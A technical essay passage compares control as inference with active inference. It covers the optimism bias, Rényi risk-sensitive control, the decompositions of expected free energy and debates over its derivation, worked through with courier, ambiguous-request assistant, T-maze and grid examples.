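### When optimism is harmless, and when it might help

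Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, put exact conditioning and maximum entropy control on a single scale. They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of divergences that includes it, and this gives a backup with a risk parameter η:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (1/η) ln E[ exp( −η V(s′) ) ]

As η goes to zero, this becomes the ordinary average of maximum entropy control, and as η goes to −1, it becomes the optimistic backup (η is −λ in the α = 1 row of the table above). Positive values make the agent risk-averse. The courier's shortcut has a value of −4.5 and a probability of 18% when η = −0.5, but a value of −9.9 and a probability of 0.1% when η = 1. According to Ito and Kashima, nobody had previously known what objective the exact posterior policy optimizes when the dynamics are random. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time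 Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) extends the connection to continuous-time systems, for both risk-seeking and risk-averse control.

Ito and Kashima prove that in a deterministic environment the maximum entropy policy is optimal for every η in their range, even though the policy is random and so the total reward still varies between attempts. An engineer who knows the environment is deterministic can therefore condition on success without any correction.

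Randomness also causes little trouble when it barely affects reward, however noisy the environment is. When outcomes differ little in value, the optimistic backup exceeds the ordinary one by about half the variance of V(s′). If the courier's penalty for finding the gate shut were 0.2 instead of 10, the optimistic value of the shortcut would be −0.178 and the correct one −0.180, compared with −2.3 and −9 in the original example.

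The courier should take the shortcut if exp(r) is the probability that a client renews a contract and the courier cares only about the renewal. The shortcut then gives a 10% chance of renewal and the road gives 5%, so conditioning on O = 1 ranks them correctly. The optimism bias is an error when rewards are amounts to add up and average, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Even in the renewal case, the courier shouldn't believe the gate will be open.

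Exploration is the other common reason to want some optimism. Ito and Kashima note that risk-seeking policies can help a learning agent balance exploration and exploitation, while risk-averse policies make control more robust. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) describes control as inference as inherently risk-seeking and presents this as useful in its method, where optimism drives exploration during optimization. The risk-neutral version of the method removes this effect. But too much optimism, from putting too much weight on the control objective, makes the method give too little weight to the dynamics and produce trajectories that the system cannot follow.

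## What does expected free energy measure?

The expected free energy of a policy, G, combines how much an agent expects to like the results with how much it expects to learn from them. G is lower when either is higher, and an active inference agent favours policies with a low G. It therefore explores on purpose, whereas an optimistic agent explores as a side effect of overrating anything that might go well.

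### The definition

A policy will bring observations that the agent has not seen yet, so active inference averages over the ones the agent predicts. Writing π for the policy,

G(π) = E_q[ ln q(s | π) − ln p~(o, s) ]

where q(s | π) is the agent's forecast of the state under the policy, and E_q is the average over the forecast states and the observations they would produce. Apart from this wider average, the formula differs from variational free energy, F, only in its second term, where a biased model p~(o, s) = p(s | o) p~(o) replaces the ordinary p(o, s). The biased model keeps the agent's knowledge of what each observation would reveal about the state. But it swaps the agent's prediction of what it will observe for the preference prior. If a policy lasts several steps, its G is usually the sum over those steps.

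Most papers on active inference use "policy" to mean a fixed sequence of actions, or plan, so G usually scores plans. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), definitions of the biased model differ in which factor the preference prior replaces, but this does not affect the information term.

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) warns that F and G are different kinds of quantity, despite their similar formulas, and that G, unlike F, is not a bound on surprise. It is therefore disputed whether the information-seeking part of G follows from minimizing F, and some papers start from the formula for G. For example, *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) states that further derivation or motivation of G is outside its scope.

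### Pragmatic and epistemic value

Putting p(s | o) p~(o) into the definition and regrouping the terms gives

G(π) = −E_q[ ln p~(o) ] − E_q[ KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) ]

The first average, without its minus sign, is the pragmatic value, which is high when the policy leads to observations the agent prefers. The second is the epistemic value, the mutual information between state and observation.

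The regrouping needs one approximation. The definition of G contains p(s | o), the exact answer from Bayes' rule, while the epistemic value contains q(s | o, π), the belief the agent would reach. If the two differ, G exceeds the right-hand side by the average KL divergence between them. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) therefore writes the relation as an inequality. Millidge and colleagues write it as an equality and assume that the agent's inference is approximately correct.

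Suppose a user asks an assistant for the Cambridge sales figures, and the company has offices in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The user is equally likely to mean either. The assistant can guess and send one set of figures, which will satisfy the user with probability 0.9 if the guess is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. Or it can ask which office the user means and get an unambiguous reply. The preference prior assigns probability 0.70 to a satisfied user, 0.04 to an unsatisfied one and 0.13 to each of the two possible replies.

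A guess satisfies the user half the time, so its pragmatic value is 0.5 ln 0.70 + 0.5 ln 0.04 = −1.79. Asking always brings one of the two replies, so its pragmatic value is ln 0.13 = −2.04. An assistant that maximized only pragmatic value would guess.

But asking provides more information. It removes all of the assistant's uncertainty, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Guessing provides only 0.37 nats, because even if the user is satisfied, the probability that the guess was right is 0.9. Subtracting each action's preference value and information value from zero gives a G of 1.42 for guessing and 1.35 for asking, so the assistant asks. This calculation looks only one step ahead, and an assistant that also planned its next message would have a further reason to ask.

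### Risk and ambiguity

The same G has a second decomposition. Mutual information is the entropy of the observations the agent predicts, minus the entropy that would remain if it knew the state:

I(s; o) = H[q(o | π)] − E_q[ H[p(o | s)] ]

Substituting this for the epistemic value and combining the first entropy with the pragmatic value gives

G(π) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ p~(o) ) + E_q[ H[p(o | s)] ]

The first term is the risk, which measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second is the ambiguity, which measures how unpredictable the observations are even when the state is known. Risk is analogous to complexity in variational free energy, and ambiguity is analogous to accuracy.

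| | Guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic value | −1.79 | −2.04 |
| Epistemic value | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Risk | 1.09 | 1.35 |
| Ambiguity | 0.33 | 0 |
| G | 1.42 | 1.35 |

Guessing has the lower risk. The assistant asks instead of guessing only because the user's replies are unambiguous, while the user's satisfaction is a noisy sign of what they wanted.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the two decompositions are exactly equal if the agent's forecasts all come from one consistent joint distribution and observations depend on actions only through the state. The equality becomes approximate when an agent combines parts of its model with beliefs that only approximate what the model implies.

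Some papers state preferences over hidden states instead of observations, and measure risk as KL( q(s | π) ‖ p~(s) ). *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) describes this version as KL control plus the ambiguity term. Levine groups KL control with control as inference. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) replaces risk over states with risk over observations by assuming that the agent's predicted belief about the state is close to the true posterior. Without that assumption, the two versions can differ. Champion and colleagues show that the version with states is never smaller than the version with observations, and since the gap depends on the policy, the two can rank policies differently.

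Champion and colleagues also show that many preferences over observations correspond to no preference over states. In their example, each of two states produces its own observation with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. An agent that wants the first observation 80% of the time would have to want the first state with probability 2 and the second with probability −1. The assistant's preference prior has the same problem. It makes satisfaction 17.5 times as probable as dissatisfaction, but even a correct guess makes satisfaction only nine times as probable. So the assistant can only use the version with preferences over observations.

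### Novelty

So far the assistant knows how the world works and is uncertain only about which office the user means. It could also be unsure of its own figures, such as the 0.9 chance that a correct guess satisfies the user. In active inference these figures are parameters of the model, written here as θ, and an agent that is learning them holds a belief about them too. Novelty is the expected information gain about them:

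Novelty = E_q[ KL( q(θ | s, o) ‖ q(θ) ) ]

Novelty is part of epistemic value, so it also lowers G. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), a recent statement of the theory by its proponents, gives G both as the negative sum of the information gain about parameters, the information gain about states and the expected log preference, and as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty.

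In models with discrete states, the agent learns by counting how often each state has produced each observation, and novelty shrinks as the counts grow. With two possible outcomes, novelty is roughly 1/(2n) after n observations. If the assistant's figures are based on ten right and ten wrong guesses, another guess adds about 0.04 nats of novelty, too little to close the gap of 0.07 between guessing and asking. If they are based on three of each, another guess adds about 0.10, and the assistant guesses, experimenting on the user to learn how users react to guesses.

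Friston and colleagues add a third kind of information gain, about which of several models is correct. They describe G as expected information gain with the agent's preferences added as costs or constraints. The emphasis differs from that of reinforcement learning, where reward is the aim and exploration is usually a means to it.

### Choosing a policy

Once every policy has a G, the agent's belief about which one to follow is

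q(π) ∝ p(π) exp( −G(π) )

where p(π) is the policy prior, which records how probable each policy was before the agent considered its consequences. This q(π) minimizes the expected G plus the KL divergence from the policy prior, so it has the same form as the policy in control as inference, with −G in place of Q. Friston and colleagues treat the whole expression as a prior, meaning that the agent expects in advance to follow policies with a low G.

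If the two options are equally probable beforehand, the assistant asks 52% of the time if it samples, and every time if it always takes the more probable option. If it has a habit of answering at once nine times in ten, the probability of asking falls to 11%. As in control as inference, habit multiplies the score, and here it easily outweighs a difference in G of 0.07.

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) uses a fuller rule that also subtracts each plan's variational free energy. This lowers the probability of plans that fit badly with the observations so far, which helps an agent that does not know which actions it has already taken. To choose an action, the agents add up the probabilities of the plans that contain each option at that step and take the one with the highest total.

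### A mouse in a maze

Sajid and colleagues removed each half of G in turn to test what the other contributes. Without preferences, minimizing G becomes maximizing information gain, which statisticians call optimal Bayesian design, and without the information term, it becomes maximizing expected utility.

In their simulation, a mouse starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with cheese in either the left or the right arm. A cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse can move twice and cannot leave the left or right arm once inside. If it enters the arm with the cheese, it gets the cheese 98% of the time. On the log scale, the mouse's preference is 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for the wrong outcome and 0 for everything else. Three agents played 50 trials each. They could not carry knowledge from one trial to the next, so they began each trial believing that the two arms were equally likely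 to hold the cheese.

The agent that minimized G went to the cue and then to the cheese in every trial, and got the highest score. The agent that maximized information gain went to the cue and then stayed there or returned to the centre, because it had nothing left to learn. The agent that maximized expected utility was as likely to wait at the centre as to visit the cue. It went on to the cheese after visiting the cue, but after waiting it had to guess where the cheese was.

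The result depends on the agents scoring fixed plans. Before the mouse sees the cue, "cue, then left" leads to the cheese half the time, so its expected utility is 0, the same as "cue, then right" and staying put. Because all the plans tie, even a small credit for information can decide between them. An agent that could plan to go wherever the cue points would expect a utility of 5.76 from visiting the cue, so it would need no credit for information. The simulation therefore shows that minimizing G makes an agent look before it acts, but not that maximizing expected utility prevents this. It also does not test how G trades learning against preferences, because the preferences are neutral on the first move.

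### How sharp the preferences are

In the Cambridge example, preferences and information pull in opposite directions, and the result depends on how sharp the preference prior is. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, build a preference prior from a reward function by making it proportional to exp(βr), where β sets the sharpness. At β = 0 the agent has no preferences, and as β grows the prior concentrates on the outcomes with the highest reward. Taking the assistant's original preferences as β = 1 gives

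| β | Satisfied | Unsatisfied | Each reply | G, guess | G, ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 2.56 | 2.74 |

Values can be compared only within a row. The order of preference is the same in every row with β above zero, but the assistant switches from asking to guessing at a β of about 1.29, because the difference in pragmatic value grows in proportion to β while the difference in information gain stays at 0.33 nats. In general, sharper preferences increase the advantage of whichever action already has the higher pragmatic value, which could be asking if a wrong guess were bad enough.

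The probability that the preference prior gives each reply also matters, and it is hard to set because the assistant does not want replies for their own sake. If we lower it from 0.13 to 0.10 for each reply and add the difference to the probability of satisfaction, G is 1.38 for guessing and 1.61 for asking, so the assistant guesses. Active inference measures preferences and information in the same unit, but whoever writes the preference prior still decides how much a nat of information is worth.

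Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β goes to infinity, the plan that minimizes G also maximizes expected reward. If several plans tie on expected reward, minimizing G selects the one with the most varied future states. In this limit, the usual way of choosing actions guarantees optimal behaviour only one step ahead, because it counts every continuation of an action, including those the agent would never choose. A recursive version called sophisticated inference, which assumes that later actions also minimize G, is optimal over any finite number of steps.

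At finite β, minimizing G means matching the preferences rather than getting the best outcome as often as possible. Suppose an agent sees the state directly and its preference prior gives 0.7 to a good outcome and 0.3 to a bad one. A plan that guarantees the good outcome has a G of 0.36, and one that brings the bad outcome 30% of the time has a G of 0. The second plan scores better because its result is uncertain, and the epistemic term rewards the agent for learning the result.

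Torresan and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid without knowing how their actions moved them. Agents given only a final goal came to rate some unfamiliar plans that missed the goal above plans that reached it. If a preference prior gives 0.92 to the goal square and 0.01 to each of the others, a plan that certainly ends on a wrong square has a risk of 4.61, while a plan whose outcome is completely unknown has a risk of 1.91. Only 0.5 of that difference comes from the one-in-nine chance of reaching the goal. The other 2.2 comes from the entropy of the predicted outcome, which here is due to the agent's ignorance. Torresan and colleagues call this an implicit epistemic drive inside the risk term, in addition to novelty. They suggest that softer preferences limit it, but softer preferences made little difference in their runs. Agents with soft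 preferences were at the goal 15% of the time and agents with hard preferences 14.2%, with ten agents of each kind.

Friston and colleagues set the balance between gaining information and satisfying preferences by hand. Their simulated agent plays a game with three coloured balls, which it can see only one at a time, and must discover which of 81 possible rules determines the correct colour. With credit for information about states, parameters and models, the agent needed 19.4 trials on average to find a rule it was confident in, compared with 28.5 for an agent with credit only for information about states. The researchers kept the agent's preferences flat until it settled on a rule, so wrong answers carried no penalty, and only then gave it a preference for correct answers.

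## Does the information-seeking term follow from free energy minimization?

Reinforcement learning researchers usually make an agent explore by adding a bonus to its reward. Proponents of active inference say they need no such bonus, because an agent that minimizes free energy will also minimize the free energy it expects in the future, which includes epistemic value. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley dispute this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*. They argue that the expected free energy, G, is not the free energy of the future, and that the quantity that better fits that name discourages exploration.

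### Extending free energy into the future

If we average variational free energy over the observations an agent predicts, each term should use the belief the agent will hold once it has seen the observation. This gives the Free Energy of the Future, or FEF:

FEF(π) = E_q[ ln q(s | o, π) − ln p~(o, s) ]

Expected free energy is almost the same:

G(π) = E_q[ ln q(s | π) − ln p~(o, s) ]

The only difference is that G uses the forecast from before the observation. Subtracting one from the other leaves

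FEF(π) − G(π) = E_q[ ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π) ]

The right-hand side is the expected information gain, I(s; o), so

G(π) = FEF(π) − I(s; o)

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley conclude that the expected free energy G contains epistemic value by construction, because its definition amounts to the free energy of the future (FEF) minus the information gain.

They also ask whether each quantity limits surprise, since avoiding surprise is the purpose of free energy minimization. Surprise here means −E_q[ ln p~(o) ], the agent's expected surprise at outcomes, measured against its preferences. The FEF is never below this. G is below it unless the agent's inference errors outweigh the information gain. Minimizing the FEF therefore limits surprise because the FEF is an upper bound, but minimizing G need not, since G is usually a lower bound.

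In the example of the ambiguous Cambridge request, expected surprise is the negative of pragmatic value. With exact inference, the FEF equals expected surprise, which is 1.79 for guessing and 2.04 for asking, so an assistant that minimizes the FEF guesses. One that minimizes G asks, because the expected information gain outweighs the higher expected surprise.

The claim that the FEF actively discourages exploration is stronger, and it depends on how one builds the biased model p~(o, s). If we factorize it as p~(o | s) q(s | π), then

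FEF(π) = −E_q[ ln p~(o | s) ] + I(s; o)

Information gain now adds to the quantity being minimized, as the complexity term does in variational free energy. But if the biased model is p(s | o) p~(o), as in the usual definition of G, the first term falls by one nat for every nat that the second term rises, so information gain has no net effect on the FEF. It does raise the FEF if, for example, the biased model gives the preferred observations the same probabilities in every state. The FEF is then 2.16 for guessing and 2.73 for asking. So extending free energy into the future does not reward information gain, and penalizes it only under some biased models.

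### The argument that agents must expect to minimize free energy

The usual argument for G is by contradiction. According to the free energy principle, everything about an organism changes to minimize free energy, including whatever determines its plans. If the organism did not expect to choose plans that minimize free energy in the future, it would choose plans that don't, and so it would not minimize free energy. It must therefore have a prior belief that it will follow plans with low expected free energy.

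Even if we accept the free energy principle, we need an extra assumption to get from what an organism does to what it believes about itself. In the mountain-car experiment, the simulated car minimized free energy from moment to moment and climbed its hill without comparing plans. The argument applies only to agents that choose their plans by predicting what they themselves will do.

The argument fails at its last step, which takes "free energy in the future" to be G. It shows at most that a planning agent should expect to keep some future version of free energy low. The FEF fits that description at least as well as G, and an agent that minimizes it doesn't seek information. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* leaves open which quantity, if any, the free energy principle requires. Its results cover only discrete time, with each time step treated separately. The original theory uses continuous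 time, where a deeper connection might still exist.

The argument makes a second substitution by replacing the model's own p(o) with the preference prior p~(o) in G. Champion and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Thomas Parr and Friston that equates the two, and object that they are different distributions. The assistant's model predicts that a guess will satisfy the user half the time, while its preference prior gives satisfaction a probability of 0.70. If the model is accurate and separate from the preferences, avoiding surprise gives the assistant no reason to satisfy the user. The argument must also assume that agents measure surprise against what they want.

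### Matching the predicted future to the preferred one

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley propose a different objective, the Free Energy of the Expected Future, or FEEF. It is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants:

FEEF(π) = KL( q(o, s | π) ‖ p~(o, s) )

With accurate inference, this equals

FEEF(π) = E_q[ KL( p(o | s) ‖ p~(o) ) ] − I(s; o)

The FEEF has the same information term as G, but derives it from a divergence that makes intuitive sense by itself. The agent keeps an accurate model for perception and a separate biased one for goals, so its preferences don't distort its perception. When the observation arrives, the FEEF, unlike G, becomes variational free energy, provided that the agent does not want the present to be different. An agent can therefore use a single objective for perception and planning, and *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* suggests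 one could even argue that the free energy principle requires this objective.

According to the paper, an agent that minimizes the FEEF explores in the same way as one that minimizes G, because the information terms are identical. That doesn't follow, because the other terms differ. The FEEF equals G minus the ambiguity, so it favours states in which observations are hard to predict. The paper counts this as an additional exploratory drive. But G is risk plus ambiguity, so subtracting the ambiguity leaves only the risk:

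| Objective | Relation to G | Guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Energy of the Future | G + information gain | 1.79 | 2.04 |
| Expected free energy | G | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| Free Energy of the Expected Future | G − ambiguity | 1.09 | 1.35 |

The assistant asks only when it minimizes G. The FEEF also includes the information gained, which is 0.69 nats for asking and 0.37 for guessing. But it adds another 0.33 nats for guessing because users react unpredictably even when the assistant has guessed right, although the assistant learns nothing from that noise. The total for guessing is then also 0.69 nats before rounding, so asking loses its advantage.

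Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, uses the same kind of divergence and argues that active inference needs neither expected free energy nor the free energy principle. He treats future observations as hidden variables and fits one belief to the model over both past and future by minimizing KL( q(s, o) ‖ p(s, o) ). For the past, the observations are known, and the divergence is variational free energy. For the future, the belief about observations uses the model's p(o | s), so the p(o | s) terms cancel and only KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) remains. To plan for a goal, the agent replaces p(s) with its preferences over states and picks the plan with the smallest divergence.

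Kenny also traces the derivation of the standard G from averaged variational free energy and finds two approximations. One is that the observation leaves the belief about the state unchanged, q(s | o) ≈ q(s). The other is that the model is roughly q(s | o) p(o). Together they make states and observations independent, which would make the information gain zero, even though G is known for rewarding information gain. If he makes neither approximation, he gets an expression with the same form as the FEF.

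Kenny still expects his agent to explore. His divergence is never smaller than an expression with the same form as the FEEF, which contains −I(s; o), so reducing the divergence should tend to increase the information gain. He admits that it might not. I think the problem is worse, because KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) does not contain p(o | s), so replacing a good sensor with a useless one would not change the score of any plan with the same predicted states. In Kenny's algebra, the information gain on the right-hand side cancels against another term, leaving a reward for reaching varied states. Active inference can therefore do without expected free energy, but it then loses the explicit reward for information.

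Kenny gains the guarantee that standard variational updates lower a KL divergence at every step. He points out that expected free energy, however one defines it, has no such guarantee.

### Four formulas for G

Champion and colleagues ask whether any single definition yields all the formulas that researchers use for G. They distinguish four:

| Formulation | G(π) |
|---|---|
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | KL( q(s \| π) ‖ p~(s) ) + E_q[ H[p(o \| s)] ] |
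| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | KL( q(o \| π) ‖ p~(o) ) + E_q[ H[p(o \| s)] ] |
| Information gain and pragmatic value | −I(s; o) − E_q[ ln p~(o) ] |
| Entropy and expected energy | −H[q(s \| π)] − E_q[ ln p~(o, s) ] |

Some older derivations move between these formulas by applying Bayes' rule to factors taken from different distributions, such as the agent's model and its current belief. Bayes' rule only holds within one joint distribution. Champion and colleagues therefore define a forecast distribution, which takes the current state from the belief and everything else from the model, and a target distribution, which holds the preferences. (These are q and p~ in the table.)

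If we start from risk over observations plus ambiguity, all four formulas follow, as long as the target uses the model's own p(o | s). But according to Champion and colleagues, nobody has rigorously justified this starting point, and requiring the target to use p(o | s) rules out many preferences, including the Cambridge assistant's. There is a justification for starting from risk over states plus ambiguity, but then only that formula and the one with entropy and expected energy follow.

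The formula with an explicit information gain can therefore be derived only from the unjustified starting point. The formula derived from the justified one still steers an agent towards states that produce predictable observations, which often helps it learn where it is. Champion and colleagues also discuss a unification in the literature that appeals to the free energy principle, but it applies only to systems without random fluctuations.

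### Adding priors that reward information

Another response is to accept that ordinary free energy lacks the information-seeking term and add it explicitly. Parr and Friston's generalised free energy (2019) led to methods that subtract a mutual information term from variational free energy, but only in the part of the model that covers the future. In the 2025 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Bert de Vries and colleagues object that this uses different objectives for the past and the future. Programmers also have to write two kinds of update for every part of the model.

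De Vries and colleagues keep a single free energy and change the model instead. They multiply it by a preference prior over states, p~(s), and by three "epistemic priors", written here as e:

F[q] = E_q[ ln q(o, s, θ, π) − ln( p(o, s, θ, π) p~(s) e(π) e(s) e(o, s) ) ]

Here π is a plan and θ, as before, the model's parameters. The 2026 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, gives the priors as

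e(π) ∝ exp( H[q(s | π)] )

e(s) ∝ exp( −E_q(θ|s)[ H[q(o | s, θ)] ] )

e(o, s) ∝ exp( KL( q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ | s) ) )

The first makes a plan more probable if its outcome is uncertain, the second favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that teach the agent about its parameters. If the belief factorizes as q(o, θ | s) q(s | π) q(π), the free energy becomes

F[q] = E_q[ G(π) ] + E_q[ ln q(o, s, θ, π) − ln p(o, s, θ, π) ] + constant

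where G is risk over states plus ambiguity minus novelty, and the second term is the complexity cost of beliefs that depart from the model.

The proof works because F contains minus the logarithm of each prior. The prior e(π) contributes −H[q(s | π)], which combines with the term from the preference prior to give the risk. The prior e(s) contributes the ambiguity, and e(o, s) contributes minus the novelty.

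Control as inference similarly defines the probability of O = 1 as exp(r). Any cost can become a factor in a probability model if we exponentiate its negative. If we removed the minus sign from e(s), the same proof would give an agent that minimizes free energy by seeking ambiguous observations. So the theorem shows that we can write G minimization as free energy minimization, but not that free energy minimization leads to G. The 2026 version acknowledges that the priors do not encode intuitive preferences and serve to make the free energy decompose this way.

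Whether the agent has a net reward for learning its parameters depends on the exact form of the priors. The 2025 version uses H[q(o | s)] in e(s), which is the entropy after averaging the distribution over the unknown parameters θ. The 2026 version instead averages the entropy itself over θ. The 2025 entropy is larger by exactly the novelty, so it cancels the novelty term and leaves no such reward, while the 2026 version avoids this cancellation.

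### Priors that depend on the belief

An ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts, but all three epistemic priors contain q, the belief the agent is trying to find. Changing the belief therefore changes the model the agent is fitting it to. The 2026 version describes this as a fixed-point problem, in which the agent has to find a belief that minimizes a free energy whose priors depend on that same belief.

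This undermines the usual reason for minimizing free energy, which is that lowering F brings the belief closer to the exact answer. If the model changes with the belief, there is no fixed answer to approach. A changing model also affects the constant in the formula above, which both versions treat as irrelevant because it does not move the minimum. That is right if the agent is only choosing among plans whose forecasts are already settled. But normalizing e(π) means dividing by the sum of exp( H[q(s | π)] ) over all plans, and this sum changes if the agent is also adjusting its forecasts.

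The 2026 version gives evidence that the optimization works in practice. With Adam, a standard optimizer, all its objectives converged in every environment, while a second optimizer, Adafactor, failed in some cases. In the largest environment, the free energy F sometimes rose during optimization, which Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries attribute to the epistemic priors pushing the policy towards information-seeking actions. The rise may be harmless, but it means we can no longer take a falling F as a sign that the agent is making progress. In the simplest environment, F seemed to converge after about 500 steps, but the agent needed about 1,500 to succeed every time, and only one of the learning rates they tried gave full success.

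### The experiments

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries compared three kinds of free energy. The first has only the preference prior, the second adds the planning correction, and the third has the epistemic priors. Where they could, they also tested standard planning with G, which scores fixed plans, and sophisticated inference. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal:

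| | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference prior only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Planning correction | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Standard planning with G | 100% | 61% | not feasible |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | not feasible |

In a T-maze like the one with the mouse and the cheese, only the agents with an information term ever visited the cue over 200 episodes. The other two guessed. The ambiguity term also favoured the cue, by 0.69 nats per step, because observations everywhere else in the maze were random. It did so whether or not the agent had anything left to learn.

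The Reactivity Maze extends the task in which an agent can turn down a dial to get a safe but smaller reward. The agent now also doesn't know which of two locations is the goal, and the penalty for choosing the wrong one equals the reward for choosing the right one. A cue reveals the goal's location. The agent with only a preference prior took the safe option every time. The agent that used standard planning with G visited the cue in only 66% of episodes, another case where evaluating fixed plans undervalues the chance to react.

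In DoorKey, an agent that sees only the nine squares around it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. Over 100 episodes, the epistemic priors did not change the success rate, and the agent with them took 30.7 steps on average, compared with 27.3 for the agent with only the planning correction. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries explain that the agent finds the key and door as it moves around, so it has no separate cue to seek out. The other two methods could not run because they have to list every possible state and observation.

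The paper concludes that the epistemic priors are necessary and sufficient for this kind of information gathering. The experiments support sufficiency in the two mazes. Necessity is harder to establish because the agents without the priors had a limitation similar to the mouse's. Their planned actions could depend on where they were but not on what the cue had shown them.

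## What exactly separates the two objectives?

Adding epistemic priors to a model gives an agent a reward for gaining information. Control as inference adds an optimality variable O to the model, but its agents get no such reward. To find out why, Millidge and colleagues list three apparent differences between the theories and show that two are only conventions.

Active inference usually scores fixed plans, while control as inference finds a policy that responds to the current state. Active inference also treats the state as hidden, while control as inference usually assumes that the agent can see it. Millidge and colleagues easily rewrite active inference for policies, and control as inference for plans and hidden states. But they cannot remove the third difference, which is how goals enter the model.

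### Term by term

Take a single future step, where q(s) is the agent's forecast of the state and q(a | s) is its policy. Control as inference, extended to hidden states, minimizes

C = E_q[ ln q(s, a) − ln p(O = 1, o, s, a) ]

and active inference, rewritten for policies, minimizes

G = E_q[ ln q(s, a) − ln p~(o, s, a) ]

The model in C is the product of p(O = 1 | s, a), p(o | s), the action prior and the dynamics. The biased model in G is the product of p~(o), p(s | o) and the action prior. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum of terms:

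| Term | In C | In G |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic value | −E_q[ r(s, a) ] | −E_q[ ln p~(o) ] |
| Action divergence | + E_q[ KL( q(a \| s) ‖ p(a \| s) ) ] | the same |
| State divergence | + KL( q(s) ‖ dynamics ) | none |
| Observation ambiguity | + E_q[ H[p(o \| s)] ] | none |
| Information gain | none | − I(s; o) |

The agent minimizes both totals, so it tries to reduce the terms with a plus sign and increase the terms with a minus sign. Millidge and colleagues use "extrinsic value" for both expected reward in control as inference and pragmatic value in active inference.

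Both objectives contain the same action divergence, which rewards policy entropy when the action prior is uniform. Millidge and colleagues point out that this reward makes an agent explore only at random, while information gain directs it towards what it does not yet know. They expect directed exploration to need much less experience.

The state divergence measures how far the agent's forecast departs from the model's dynamics. It is zero once we hold the dynamics fixed, as Levine does to correct the optimism bias. Millidge and colleagues contrast it with information gain, because C rewards keeping two beliefs about the state close together and G rewards driving two beliefs apart. An agent could have both terms without contradiction, though, because they involve different pairs of beliefs. The state divergence compares the forecast with the dynamics, and the information gain compares the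 belief after an observation with the forecast before it.

This extension of control as inference adds an observation ambiguity term, which Millidge and colleagues say draws the agent towards observations that clearly reveal the state. In the example of the ambiguous Cambridge request, suppose the assistant's reward is the log preference, ln p~(o), and the dynamics are fixed. The term then raises C for guessing from 1.79 to 2.11 and leaves C for asking at 2.04, so the assistant asks instead of guessing, by the same margin of 0.07 as an assistant that minimizes G.

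The margins match because G equals C minus the entropy of the predicted observations. That entropy is ln 2 for both actions, since each leads to two equally likely observations.

However, the ambiguity term probably does not belong in C. Once an observation has arrived, the term helps the agent estimate the current state, but no action can change the term. A future observation is a hidden variable, so inference has to include it in q. The agent's belief about it is then just p(o | s), and the two copies of p(o | s) cancel. Exact control as inference therefore does not favor clear observations, and with matched rewards and fixed dynamics it differs from G only by the information gain.

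### Value in the likelihood or in the prior

Millidge and colleagues attribute the information gain to where value enters the model. Control as inference encodes value in a likelihood, p(O = 1 | s, a), which is the probability of the evidence O = 1 given the state and action. Active inference encodes it in p~(o), a prior over observations.

A joint distribution over states and observations can be split in two ways:

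p(o, s) = p(o | s) p(s) = p(s | o) p(o)

To give an agent goals, we can replace one factor and leave the other alone. If we replace the likelihood, the biased model is p~(o | s) p(s), and the objective (leaving out actions) becomes

E_q[ ln q(s) − ln p~(o, s) ] = −E_q[ ln p~(o | s) ] + KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) )

If we replace the prior over observations, the biased model is p(s | o) p~(o), and we get

E_q[ ln q(s) − ln p~(o, s) ] = −E_q[ ln p~(o) ] − E_q[ ln p(s | o) − ln q(s) ]

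When the agent's inference is exact, the last average is the information gain. Bayes' rule shows how it got there:

ln p(o | s) = ln p(o) + ln( p(s | o) / p(s) )

On average, the log-likelihood exceeds the log-probability of the observation by the information gain. Stating preferences about o while keeping p(s | o) is therefore the same as paying the agent a reward of

ln p~(o) + ln( p(s | o) / q(s) )

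The second part rewards observations that raise the probability of the true state. If the user replies "Massachusetts", the assistant gets ln 0.13 + ln(1 / 0.5) = −2.04 + 0.69 = −1.35, which is the G of 1.35 for asking with the sign reversed. An assistant that already knew which office the user meant would get only −2.04 for the same reply.

In control as inference, reward depends on what happens in the world, while active inference also rewards the agent for changes in its own beliefs. No fixed reward function r(s, a) can express this additional reward, because it depends on what the agent believed beforehand. This difference is more basic than the choice between a variable O and a preference prior.

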